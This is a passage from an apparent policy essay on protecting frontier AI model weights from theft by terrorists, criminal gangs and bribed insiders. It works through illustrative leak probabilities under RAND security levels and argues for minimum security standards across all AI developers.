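Most terrorists could not mount even a level 3 attack. The only terrorist groups RAND places at that level are well-resourced ones, so the others would have to buy a stolen model or wait for someone to publish it. Security that stops criminal gangs and leakers would therefore block most of the ways these groups could get a frontier model, though a copy stolen by a state could still leak.

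Security also doesn't have to stop gangs forever. Suppose, using invented figures, that criminals have a 3% chance each month of stealing and publishing a poorly guarded model, and a 0.5% chance if the developer has reached SL3. If an equally capable model becomes free to download after four months, the better security cuts the chance of a leak before then from about 11% to 2%. If no public model catches up for two years, it cuts the chance from 52% to 11%. Partial security can therefore be nearly sufficient for a capability that is about to spread anyway, but it leaves a worrying risk for one that should stay contained for years.

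Insiders are probably the largest gap in today's protection against criminals. A gang that can't defeat the software may still be able to bribe someone with access, and Anthropic's standard does not cover such insiders. Requiring a second person's approval helps a great deal if that person checks properly. If one in 200 employees with access would take a bribe, the chance that two chosen at random both would is about 1 in 40,000. But the gang needs only one corrupt employee if the other approves requests without reading them. Fixing this would take careful checking and fewer people with access, both of which are much cheaper than an isolated data centre.

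Better security at one company can also send thieves to another. The earlier calculation with five developers did not account for this, because it assumed that each developer's chance of a leak was independent. A gang that wants any model able to help with a virus will choose the developer with the weakest protection, and improvements at the other four will do nothing to stop it. A minimum standard across all developers is therefore more useful against criminals than excellent security at one. OpenAI and Anthropic have similar ratings, according to the *Financial Times*, but a smaller company with an equally dangerous biology model might have far weaker defences.

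Finally, the controls that stop criminals today may not stop them in future. RAND defined its classes in 2024 by the people, time and money available for an attack. In its September threat report, Anthropic found that AI lets attackers work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. If one professional with good AI tools can do what used to take ten, an operation that RAND would have placed in its second class may now be as dangerous as one in its third. Developers will have to keep strengthening their defences to remain at level 3, even if they only want to keep out criminals.
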